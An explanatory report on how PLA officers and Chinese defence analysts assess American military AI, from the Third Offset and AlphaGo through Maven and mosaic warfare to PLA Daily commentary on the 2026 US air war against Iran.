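# How the PLA and Chinese defense analysts assess the American lead in military AI

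## Who writes about American military AI in China, and with what authority?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the state, and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. For about a decade, its officers, scholars and engineers have written publicly about artificial intelligence in war, mostly in Chinese and very often with the United States in mind. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) counts thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles on how China might use AI and related technology in war.

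Most of these texts don't have the authority of the high command, and foreign readers regularly confuse them with the few that do. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gives the example of a Guardian headline that attributed to "state media" the view that China should plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market tabloid that doesn't speak for anyone in the leadership.

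### The institutions and their outlets

The Central Military Commission (CMC) has the highest authority. Xi appointed six members in 2022. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli. Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that this left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline-inspection officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Very few people could therefore speak for the commission in 2026, though its newspaper still came out every day.

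That newspaper is PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao), founded in 1956. According to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), it operates inside the CMC's political work system, with a staff of serving personnel and military civilians, and official rules require subscriptions down to squad level. In 2025 it printed more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles on Xi's thinking and the party's agenda. Its theory pages, under labels such as "Military Forum", carry essays on how future wars will be fought. Its foreign-military pages describe what other armed forces are buying and testing. Its publisher also runs the defence ministry's website and China Military Online, where most of the paper's foreign readers read it.

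The longer and more specialised writing comes from the PLA's research and teaching bodies. The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing is the main institute for strategy and doctrine and publishes China Military Science, the leading journal of military theory. The National Defense University, also in Beijing, educates senior officers, and its journal mostly covers command and strategy. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha trains technical officers, and its journal is mainly for engineers.

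PLA authors write only some of the Chinese literature on military AI. Bresnick examined 59 Chinese journal articles on obstacles to military AI and found that PLA affiliates had written 20, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. Eight listed no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals managed by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies, so an article in what looks like a military journal may not have a military author.

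Defence ministry spokesmen and Junzhengping, a commentary account on social media, reach the public faster. The spokesmen answer reporters' questions at regular briefings. Their ministry mainly deals with foreign militaries and the press, and it does not command troops, which is the CMC's role. China Military Online lists Junzhengping among its official channels. The account's name is a pun: *jun* sounds like the word for "military" and *ping* like the word for "commentary".

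### Ranking the voices

Students of Chinese politics have long sorted such texts by who stands behind them. The standard account is by the American analysts Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, who wanted to know which Chinese statements signal that Beijing may use force. Applied to writing about military AI, their scheme gives roughly this order, from the most authoritative down:

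1. A leader's speech. The speaker's office decides its weight, and in the armed forces nobody outranks the CMC's chairman and vice-chairmen. Godwin and Miller trust the version in official Chinese media over a foreign report of the same words, because officials have vetted it.
2. A ministry statement. Their model here is the foreign ministry, where a formal statement in the ministry's name outranks a spokesman's statement, which in turn outranks a remark at a press briefing. The defence ministry's output can reasonably be sorted the same way, which puts a spokesman's reply about the Pentagon well below a formal statement.
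3. An unsigned commentary. Editorials and "commentator articles" in PLA Daily speak for the paper as an institution. They still rank below the equivalent pieces in People's Daily, the only newspaper that speaks for the party's Central Committee. Pen-name commentary such as Junzhengping's is harder to place. The China Project reports that the scholar Michael Swaine first called the comparable "Zhong Sheng" column in People's Daily quasi-authoritative, then downgraded it to a prominent kind of non-authoritative source.
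4. A signed theory article. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes essays in official military media as "far from authoritative guidance", though the military establishment tacitly endorses what it prints.
5. A technical paper. It commits its authors and perhaps their laboratory.

This order of authority is useful but weak at the very top, because a text's authority comes from its author's office, which he can lose. In November 2025 Zhang Youxia published a list of key tasks for defence modernisation in People's Daily. K. Tristan Tang, in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 26, Issue 3* (2026), notes that Zhang named networked information systems and unmanned, intelligent warfare as urgent priorities, and that his list differed from the party centre's. When it appeared, the list was about as authoritative as a military text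 gets without Xi's name on it, but ten weeks later Zhang was under investigation.

Less authoritative sources can also be more informative. Leaders speak about AI in a sentence or two, while an engineer writing for other engineers may spend ten pages on why a sensor fails. Bresnick thinks such authors are unlikely to mislead their colleagues on purpose, but adds that they may not know about secret programmes, may lack permission to discuss them, and may censor themselves. By contrast, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2015), in *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea*, regards PLA academics who appear in the popular media as propagandists who shape opinion at home and whose statements Beijing can disown.

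Lim, who searched some 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword, gives the most careful account of what the paper can show. Everything in it needs institutional authorisation, so it cannot show what individual officers privately believe. A line that the editors print repeatedly over years does establish a position the institution has committed itself to, though a line printed only once establishes much less.

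### Intelligentization and the other basic terms

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three stages that overlap in practice. Mechanization means equipping a force with engine-powered machines such as tanks, aircraft and ships. Informatization means linking that equipment through information technology, so that commanders can direct it better, strike precisely and make use of space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) means bringing AI and related technologies into the force. At the 2017 party congress, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization, so the PLA was starting on AI before it had finished informatization.

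Two American ideas, the kill chain and the OODA loop, turn up constantly in this literature. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target through striking it to assessing the damage. The observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop comes from the American air force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts, and then has to observe again because the action has changed things. Whoever goes round faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Dahm found Chinese authors calling the decision step the loop's bottleneck, and they expect AI to help most there. China Military Online's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026) ("Grasping how combat systems evolve towards intelligentization"), a PLA Daily essay by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, likewise argues that networks now collect more data in real time than people can process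 by hand, and that AI inside the OODA loop would speed up the whole system.

Intelligentization entered top-level documents in stages. The government's 2019 defence white paper contains the phrase *zhinenghua zhanzheng chuxian duanni*, which the official English version renders as "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Dahm prefers something closer to "there are indications" that it is emerging, a stronger claim because it means such warfare has begun to appear. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, then gave an instruction to "accelerate integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, still uses the white paper's wording seven years later, describing intelligentized war as showing its first signs.

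Neither document explains how the PLA would fight such a war. The PLA has published no official doctrine of intelligentized war, and Bresnick considers the vagueness of the term deliberate. The public writing on the subject is a debate. Dahm sees a precedent in the 2002 white paper, which announced that war was moving towards informatization. Military writers then argued for years, and a doctrine emerged from their debate. If intelligentization is taking the same route, a future doctrine will draw partly on the theory articles of the 2020s, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

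### How to read one article

On 25 November 2026, PLA Daily ran an essay by Zhang Xicheng (2026), *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"). The essay is short and ordinary, so it is good to practice on.

Zhang's article is signed, so it does not represent the paper's view, but the byline gives no rank or unit. Zhang could be a staff officer, an instructor or a political writer. Erickson, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, quotes the analyst Peter Mattis on the need for "close attention to authorship and affiliation" when judging how much a PLA text matters. By contrast with Zhang's article, an October essay on AI and command, China Military Online's *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (2026) ("AI is reshaping the command-support system of modern war"), ends with a note placing its authors, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, in the joint operations college of the National Defense University.

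The copy of Zhang Xicheng's article credited to China Military Online (2026) on another state news site links back to page two of the printed PLA Daily. According to Lingua Sinica's *Spare Words Win Wars*, the paper's front page mirrors that of People's Daily on most days, which leaves the inside pages for the military's own business. Page two is prominent enough that the paper opened a long anti-corruption series there in November 2025. Zhang Xicheng's article ran in the "Strong Military Forum" column. A day earlier, the separate "Military Forum" column had carried Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in cognition in intelligentized war"), a much longer and more abstract essay on how commanders and machines will share the work of thinking. Two state news sites reposted Zhang Xicheng's article within hours, which widened its audience but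 did not raise its rank.

Zhang compares preparation for intelligentized war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. He writes that the power of intelligentization has begun to show in recent conflicts, which is close to the white paper's wording. PLA writers like to speak of "overtaking on the curve", meaning that a change of technology lets a slower competitor get past. Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to do it. Zhang instead uses the phrase as a warning that if the PLA falls half a beat behind in the new fields, the chance to overtake may not come again. One author's use of the phrase isn't a change in the official line, but it would be worth noticing if unsigned commentaries started to use it the same way.

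More than half of the essay is about the PLA's own faults. Zhang complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old habit, using intelligent platforms as if they were fighting a mechanized war. Without connected data and trained people, Zhang writes, advanced machines are just "technological ornaments". The CMC's newspaper printed the essay, so the institution evidently allows this complaint. Zhang names no systems and gives no figures or dates, and the essay does not show how many units are at fault or whether anyone has new orders to fix the problem.

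### The opponent without a name

Zhang writes of "opponents" and never mentions the United States. Sheng, Liang and Song write of "the world's major countries", and the October essay on rules and algorithms refers to "great-power" rivalry. Other authors use "a powerful enemy" (*qiangdi*) or "a certain country" (*mouguo*). In most discussions of high-technology war, readers are supposed to take such terms to mean the United States.

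Whether Chinese analysts name the United States depends on what they are writing about. Li and Ji, who are reporting on foreign militaries, freely name the American armed forces, GenAI.mil (the Pentagon's generative AI project) and the Maven targeting system. Theory writers probably leave the name out because describing how the PLA should beat the Americans comes close to naming the enemy in a future war. But the general terms they use don't always stand for the United States. "Opponents" can include Taiwan's forces or Japan's, and a sentence about "major countries" may really be about all of them.

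Chinese analysts use the United States as their yardstick partly because it has the armed forces the PLA would most like to equal. Dahm notes that Xi's goal of a "world-class military" by mid-century amounts to parity with them. The United States also supplied much of the vocabulary, including the OODA loop. And it is the country the PLA might have to fight. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) describes a force focused on being able to seize Taiwan in the face of American intervention. The American targeting systems that PLA officers write about may one day be used against their own ships.

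## What did the PLA learn from American AI programmes before 2025?

The PLA was used to learning about American technology by watching American wars. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) traces the PLA's ideas about networked operations to the 1991 Gulf War. At first there was no comparable war in which to observe AI, so Chinese officers had to work from a Pentagon strategy, a board game and a series of programmes, some of which were still mostly plans.

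### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the innovation drive that led to the Third Offset Strategy. An offset is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths. Nuclear weapons were the first, and the second combined stealth, precision strike and battle networks. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, explains in a paper for the Hoover Institution that the third relied on learning systems, teams of humans and machines, and autonomous weapons. The strategy was a response to Chinese and Russian sensors and missiles, which were making it harder for American forces to get close to either country.

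PLA authors were writing about the Third Offset Strategy within days of its announcement. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (2016) describes an article from that same November by Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at air force colleges. They saw the strategy as an extension of existing American policy towards China. They had doubts about it because it would need broad support in Washington to get funding, and because technology spreads so easily that any lead would be hard to keep. Ye Jianjun, a professor at the PLA's academy of international relations, objected on political grounds and called it "Cold War thinking".

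Three researchers at a state missile company, Chen Liling, Zhao Shuang and Wang Liping, gave a more technical reading in 2016. They thought the strategy depended on precision-guided weapons, which in turn depend on electronic warfare. Russian jamming of Ukraine's satellite navigation had reminded the Americans how vulnerable this made the weapons. A weapon without a reliable satellite signal has to operate more independently, so the United States was looking for more intelligent systems. They expected American drones to become more autonomous, with humans still in control.

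By early 2017 there were hundreds of Chinese papers on the US Third Offset Strategy. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, sorts them into three groups. Some authors thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms, some thought it was a hoax to hide American weakness, and some thought it was a real attempt to keep a technological lead. Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Academy of Military Sciences, was closest to the third view. He thought the United States was anxious about its relative decline and wanted to deter challengers.

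Fan doubted that it would work as well as the earlier offsets, which were aimed at a single declared enemy, the Soviet Union, and backed by an American economy that produced about 34 per cent of world output. By Fan's figures, that share had fallen to about 23 per cent, the Pentagon faced budget cuts, and China had studied how competition helped to ruin the Soviet economy. But he also notes that the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in science, whereas China was 20 to 30 years behind in semiconductors and system software. This gap seems to weaken his argument, because it is a reason to expect a technological offset to work better against China.

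Fan's brief barely mentions AI. It lists "smart weapons" along with 3D printing and lasers, but never uses the term "artificial intelligence". *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that other PLA researchers were already following the strategy's work on AI, robotics and autonomous guidance, and worrying about a "generational gap" between the two militaries. They remembered having fallen behind in the previous revolution, in information technology.

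### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory rather than the Pentagon, made AI vivid to the PLA. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen, in China. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, argues that the game had done more than any war to shape the PLA's thinking about military AI. AlphaGo used one set of neural networks to choose moves and another to judge the state of the board. It learned first from human games and then by playing itself, and it found tactics that human players had never tried.

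Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, published an article on AI "disruptively changing the rules of the game" three days after the match with Lee ended. In April, China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. In August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department published a commentary in the party's theory journal, Qiushi. According to the Hoover Institution paper, the department wrote that the match had demonstrated AI's great potential in operational command, war-gaming and decision support. The commentary is much better evidence of official interest than Chen's article because it came from the high command.

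PLA strategists were most impressed that a machine had handled complex strategy. One commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The analogy is flawed because both players can see the whole board, while commanders can't see the whole battlefield. Some officers hoped technology would help commanders see more of it. Kania cites Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, who wanted big data and cloud computing to make command more "scientific" and reduce the fog of war. Kania also found PLA authors who warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should use it only where there was a real need.

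AlphaGo also gave PLA researchers a reason to re-examine Deep Green, a project that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the mid-2000s. Deep Green was meant to help commanders by generating courses of action, comparing them and predicting their results. Several PLA articles analysed it closely. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so war-gaming was another natural use for AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) reports that Chinese strategists concluded from AlphaGo that an AI could invent better tactics than a human player. An AI that did this for the "blue force", the PLA's mock enemy, could make exercises more realistic.

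General Liu Guozhi, who ran the CMC's science and technology commission, drew the broadest conclusion: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

### Project Maven, the joint AI centre and joint command

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts review huge volumes of drone footage, according to Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026). FORCE's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy* lists Maven among the strategy's near-term efforts, which gave AI narrow tasks under human supervision. Years later, Maven grew into a targeting system that American forces used in combat.

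Chinese authors recognised the problem Maven was meant to solve, because the PLA had it too. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023) cites a 2018 paper by Qiao, Su and An which found that the PLA had extensive surveillance and reconnaissance equipment but lacked AI tools to process what it collected. That finding closely matches Maven's purpose, but the match doesn't show that Maven prompted it. Shared vocabulary is slightly better evidence of influence. The Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team ran Maven, and Bassler and Noon note that Chinese theorists also write of "algorithmic warfare" and want "battlefield perception systems" to turn sensor data into sets of targets for commanders.

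In 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI across the services, and in 2022 it merged the centre into a larger office. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), civilian scholars at Shanghai International Studies University, have also written about such reorganisations. They describe a Pentagon that has built its organisation and management around AI while recruiting specialists, raising research spending and drawing in private industry. They expect other countries to make changes in response and urge China to watch closely and prepare.

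Joint all-domain command and control was more ambitious. The Pentagon wanted to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, so that an air force radar could guide an army missile, with AI helping to match sensors to weapons. PLA writers saw much the same uses for AI in command. Lee cites a Chinese article in which Zhou and Chen write that AI could provide strategic early warning, assist decisions, integrate joint command in one information environment and allocate resources better.

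It is harder to tell which military was following the other. In 2022 the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military described "multi-domain precision warfare" as a new "core operational concept" of the PLA, which would use its information network to find and strike weak points in the American system. American officials see the concept as an answer to joint all-domain command. But China's 2015 defence white paper had already referred to "system-versus-system operations", several years before the Pentagon adopted its plan. Lee describes the underlying Chinese aim as striking many parts of an enemy's system at once, on the model of the Gulf War. The American campaign in that war may explain more of the resemblance than joint all-domain command does.

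Bassler and Noon think the American and Chinese efforts could end in parity. They think the Americans might keep a slight advantage because they leave more decisions to junior commanders, while the PLA seems to want AI to strengthen control from the top.

### Mosaic warfare and Replicator

DARPA's "mosaic warfare" was a design for a force made of many small, cheap parts instead of a few expensive aircraft and ships. AI-enabled command would combine these parts in different ways for different tasks, according to a paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. Destroying one part would then matter less. The purpose was to defeat China's strategy of hitting critical American information nodes, according to DSIAC's *DARPA’s Mosaic Warfare* (2019), so PLA authors who studied the design were studying an American response to their own plans.

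Zhao, Wang and two colleagues assess mosaic warfare in *Analysis of Combat Concept of "Mosaic Warfare" and Countermeasures*. Three of the four work at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy and the fourth at a military unit in Urumqi. They consider the concept clearly directed and innovative, though with roots in earlier American ideas. They expect it to make targets harder to protect, affect the fight for control of the electromagnetic spectrum and make war more sudden.

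In *Mosaic Warfare*, Dai Mengyuan (2024), of a Beijing laboratory for game-playing and decision-making AI, traces mosaic warfare to the Third Offset and describes its aim as a war that the opponent cannot understand. The force is supposed to spread out and regroup so that it can keep fighting while the opponent's countermeasures lose their effect. Dai sees serious technical and human obstacles but doesn't dismiss the idea, because the United States has explored it for a long time and has many advanced projects under way. In Dai's view, the results of these projects can feed into other reforms, so they could improve the American military even if mosaic warfare fails as a complete design.

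In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. American commanders spoke of a "Hellscape", a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems to slow a Chinese invasion. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesman replied that advocates of Hellscape should "prepare themselves to burn in hell". PLA media called the United States a "paper tiger" and predicted that the plan would fail.

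Erickson (2026) quotes these replies in presenting *Crossing a Hellscape*, a study of PLA views by Ian Easton of the US Naval War College. The study finds that Chinese military analysts appear to take the American concepts seriously despite the public scorn. This is plausible because spokesmen are addressing an audience, while an analyst who underestimates the drones could mislead the people who have to cross the strait.

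The PLA also had its own reasons to take drones in large numbers seriously. The Hoover Institution paper records that a Chinese state defence company flew a swarm of 200 fixed-wing drones in May 2018 and that China's Military Museum has displayed a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, both years before Replicator.

### Did the PLA copy American concepts?

Kania argued that the PLA began by tracking American initiatives and then started to develop its own ideas. She expected the two approaches to move further apart because the PLA has a different command culture. Its senior officers tend to centralise decisions and distrust subordinates, so they may welcome AI that lets them bypass weak staff, but they may also refuse to hand control to a machine. Kania didn't claim to know which tendency would be stronger, and in 2017 she found no agreed PLA theory of AI in war.

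PLA theorists adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Kania also found the distinction in a patent for controlling several drones at once. She judges that the PLA adapted its terms for human-machine coordination and "hybrid" intelligence mainly from American writings too, often without defining them clearly.

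"Dissipative warfare" is a good example of a Chinese concept that isn't copied from a Pentagon programme, although it shares the American goal of disrupting enemy systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* attributes it to a PLA Daily article by Wang Ronghui. The term recalls the physics of systems that keep their internal order by exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings. In Wang's version, a military tries to preserve order in its own system while creating disorder in the enemy's, and this replaces the older aim of wearing the enemy down. *Dissipative Warfare* predicts that the PLA will adopt the concept to some degree, but one signed essay is weak evidence for that.

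Many PLA concepts mix American and Chinese ideas. Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* quotes a Chinese list of core ideas for "intelligent operations" that includes "multi-domain integration", which sounds American, and "full use of AppCloud", which doesn't. The PLA also influenced American concepts, since the Third Offset and mosaic warfare were partly responses to it.

Lee's 2023 study found that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, seemed to think the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. It was still trying to carry out the reforms and build the basic capabilities that ordinary uses require. Lee points to Chinese commentators, including Xi, who say the PLA lacks the organisation and skilled people for warfare between complex systems. He also cites CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a survey of 52 Chinese articles from late 2017 to 2020, which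 found that the PLA had not reached the official consensus on AI's basic attributes that it would need to write a doctrine.

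## What do PLA analysts conclude from the American AI drive and the Iran war of 2026?

Before 2026, PLA analysts judged American military AI mainly from plans, exercises and other countries' wars. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its forces to adopt AI much faster, and seven weeks later those forces used AI to help pick targets in a large air war against Iran.

### The January strategy

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, set out the strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its aim of making the American military "an AI-first warfighting force across all components". *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026) describes a move from limited uses of AI to building it into the chain of command, intelligence work and operational planning.

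Hegseth argued that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their becoming available. Microsoft had recently needed 18 months to get a version of ChatGPT onto the government's secure cloud. Hegseth accepted that haste carried risks, but his memorandum ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that exercises that don't use AI now face a review by Pentagon cost officials.

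In their October essay in PLA Daily, the National Defense University scholars Li and Ji wrote that the American military had moved from "single-point algorithms" to a whole system of AI agents, data platforms and large models. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. They singled out an "agent network" project under the January strategy and a tool from the American company Dataminr, now working inside Maven, whose agents analyse public sources of intelligence. The essay opened with a recent American air force experiment at Nellis air base, the fifth in a series, which tested how well AI could process battlefield data and propose actions in a hard-fought simulated battle.

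### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. In the first 24 hours they struck more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, described it as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq (Bloomberg Government 2026, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*). The White House says American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

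The main software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Klare relays how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes it. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It helps identify targets, finds the American unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a course of action, including the line of attack and the weapon. An officer can then choose a target and a strike by clicking on a screen. Staff used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this. Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude model since late 2024, though the Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military work. With Claude, commanders could rank targets by importance and get a new list within minutes of a damage report.

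Also on 28 February, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, and Klare at more than 170. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still didn't show the change. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. American officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed human error. These accounts could both be true, since software that ranks targets quickly will do the same with targets based on outdated records. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

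The campaign did not end the war. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz.

### The "turning point" commentary

The Tribune's *China draws lessons from US campaign in Iran* lists the first five lessons that China's military media drew from the war, none of them about AI. China Military Bugle, the military's international press account, posted them on 3 March. It warned of the enemy within, blind faith in peace and the illusion of victory, and praised superior firepower and self-reliance.

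In the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) noted that PLA writing on AI had increased markedly by 1 April. Several articles linked AI to a faster OODA loop. Some also warned of a "Tacitus trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and, with it, the commander's authority.

PLA Daily published its most quoted article on the war on 23 April, a commentary that Liu reported for the South China Morning Post in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary claimed that the war was the first in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. It argued that this "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's military potential and strategic value, and that AI-driven warfare had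 reached a "turning point". It concluded that a rapid shift to AI in combat was "inevitable" and that the PLA had to speed up its own shift to gain the advantage in future wars.

Liu's full report also sets out what the commentary wanted the PLA to work on:

- AI should identify and track targets in real time, warn of threats and predict what the enemy intends. The commentary put most of its emphasis on this kind of awareness.
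- In command, AI should simulate battles, generate several plans and compare them in numbers. It should also help units respond to sudden threats within seconds and share data across platforms for joint operations.
- In logistics, AI should predict maintenance and supply needs from how equipment is used and lost. Unmanned vehicles should carry supplies over the dangerous last stretch to the front.
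- AI-guided munitions should find their targets despite electronic interference, and unmanned systems should attack in swarms. Humans should stay "in the loop" when they fight alongside machines.
- AI should defend networks against hacking, help with jamming and resist enemy jamming, and screen out disinformation.
- The PLA should develop "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's kill chains.

This list includes supply vehicles and disinformation, while the claim about Iran covers only intelligence, targeting, planning and assessment. It reads like a general programme for intelligentization, with the war as a new reason to hurry. Even if AI worked well for the Americans in Iran, the PLA might not gain as much from it, because its data, officers and opponents are different.

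Liu's report doesn't name the commentary's author, so it could express the newspaper's own view or only that of an individual writer. Either way, the Central Military Commission's newspaper published a commentary saying that an American campaign had proved the value of military AI.

The claim that the war was a "first" had already come from Palantir, which sells Maven. In March its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations*, from the Turkish think tank SETA, disputes the label because armed forces had already tested and refined such uses of AI on other fronts. PLA Daily's claim is narrower than Sankar's and easier to defend, since it concerns AI in every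 stage of one campaign. It is still hard to check from outside because the Pentagon hasn't published how much each stage relied on AI.

### Speed depends on preparation

Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), by the American analyst Tye Graham, surveys what many other PLA authors were writing about the war at the same time. On 13 April Xu Fangming, of the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in PLA Daily that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled kill webs. A kill web connects many sensors, commanders and weapons, so information can take another route if an enemy breaks one link, which would be enough to stop a linear kill chain.

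Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and see a role for AI in fusing intelligence, ranking targets, planning routes, carrying out autonomous attacks and coordinating manned and unmanned aircraft. Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described a similar design that would combine drone video, intercepted signals, satellite images, public reports and electronic-warfare data to generate plans and pass targets to weapons.

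Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, gives more of the credit to preparation. In Kuang's account, American AI could speed up targeting in Iran because people had spent years supplying it with data. They had recruited human sources, collected signals, mapped their targets' daily routines and rehearsed the operation. Kuang calls this "pre-positioned intelligence preparation" and warns that even powerful algorithms produce little of value from unreliable or outdated information.

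Li and Ji's October essay supports Kuang with an Israeli example. They cite reports that Israel broke into Iran's traffic-monitoring network years in advance, used AI to analyse the footage, and gradually learned the movements and habits of some Iranian officials, which helped it kill them. AI got through more footage than people could watch, but the operation depended on access that Israel had gained long before.

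Li and Ji also write the most about damage assessment. Traditionally, aircraft return to photograph the target and analysts study the pictures. This is slow and imprecise, and a commander can't tell whether to strike again until it is finished. Li and Ji describe foreign projects to shorten the wait, including a planned Japanese satellite that would let forces assess damage and correct their fire during an attack. PLA Daily's April commentary includes damage assessment in the cycle that AI had entered, but Liu's account of the commentary's priorities doesn't mention that step.

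Nearly all of these texts therefore mention speed, usually as a result of combining data. Planning is the next most common theme, and most authors want AI to offer options and a human to choose. Li and Ji describe a Ukrainian system called Marichka that compares forces, estimates losses and draws several plans on a map, while the commander decides on objectives, timing and troops.

Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei were more sceptical about speed in a PLA Daily essay on 3 November. They wrote that weapons and combat systems are close to their physical speed limits, so further gains bring rapidly shrinking returns. They think advantage will come from how fast a force learns during the war. For example, an aircraft that has just fought the enemy might, within minutes, pass what it has learned to aircraft fighting elsewhere, which would update their software before the enemy could use the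 same tactic on them.

Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also of the Academy of Military Sciences, focused more on Iran's side of the war. Graham reports that they described a change from "force-on-force confrontation" to "systems competition" and discussed how cheap Iranian drones used up expensive American interceptors.

Graham concludes that the war mostly reinforced ideas the PLA already held, and he doesn't think these publications prove that the PLA has changed its doctrine, forces or purchases. The agreement among the authors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they already held a theory about networks and intelligent systems before the war, write for institutions committed to that theory, and worked largely from the same foreign reports. An officer who thought AI had mattered little in Iran would have had less reason to write about it, and perhaps less chance of being published.

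### What the authors leave out

Li and Ji warn that when algorithms produce more of the assessments, the algorithms' speed will also multiply the harm from a misjudgement, and they call for human review and clear lines of responsibility. They do not mention the school in Minab, which would have been an obvious example. Their essay appeared on 12 October, three weeks after Bloomberg reported that American forces had used AI when deciding to strike the school. China.com's *美军战争初期袭击伊朗女子学校致百余人死亡，被曝当时用了AI技术* (2026) ("US strike on Iranian girls' school early in the war killed over a hundred; AI reportedly used") had carried that news to Chinese readers. Li and Ji do mention the risk to civilians from Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, so civilian harm from military AI was not a forbidden subject.

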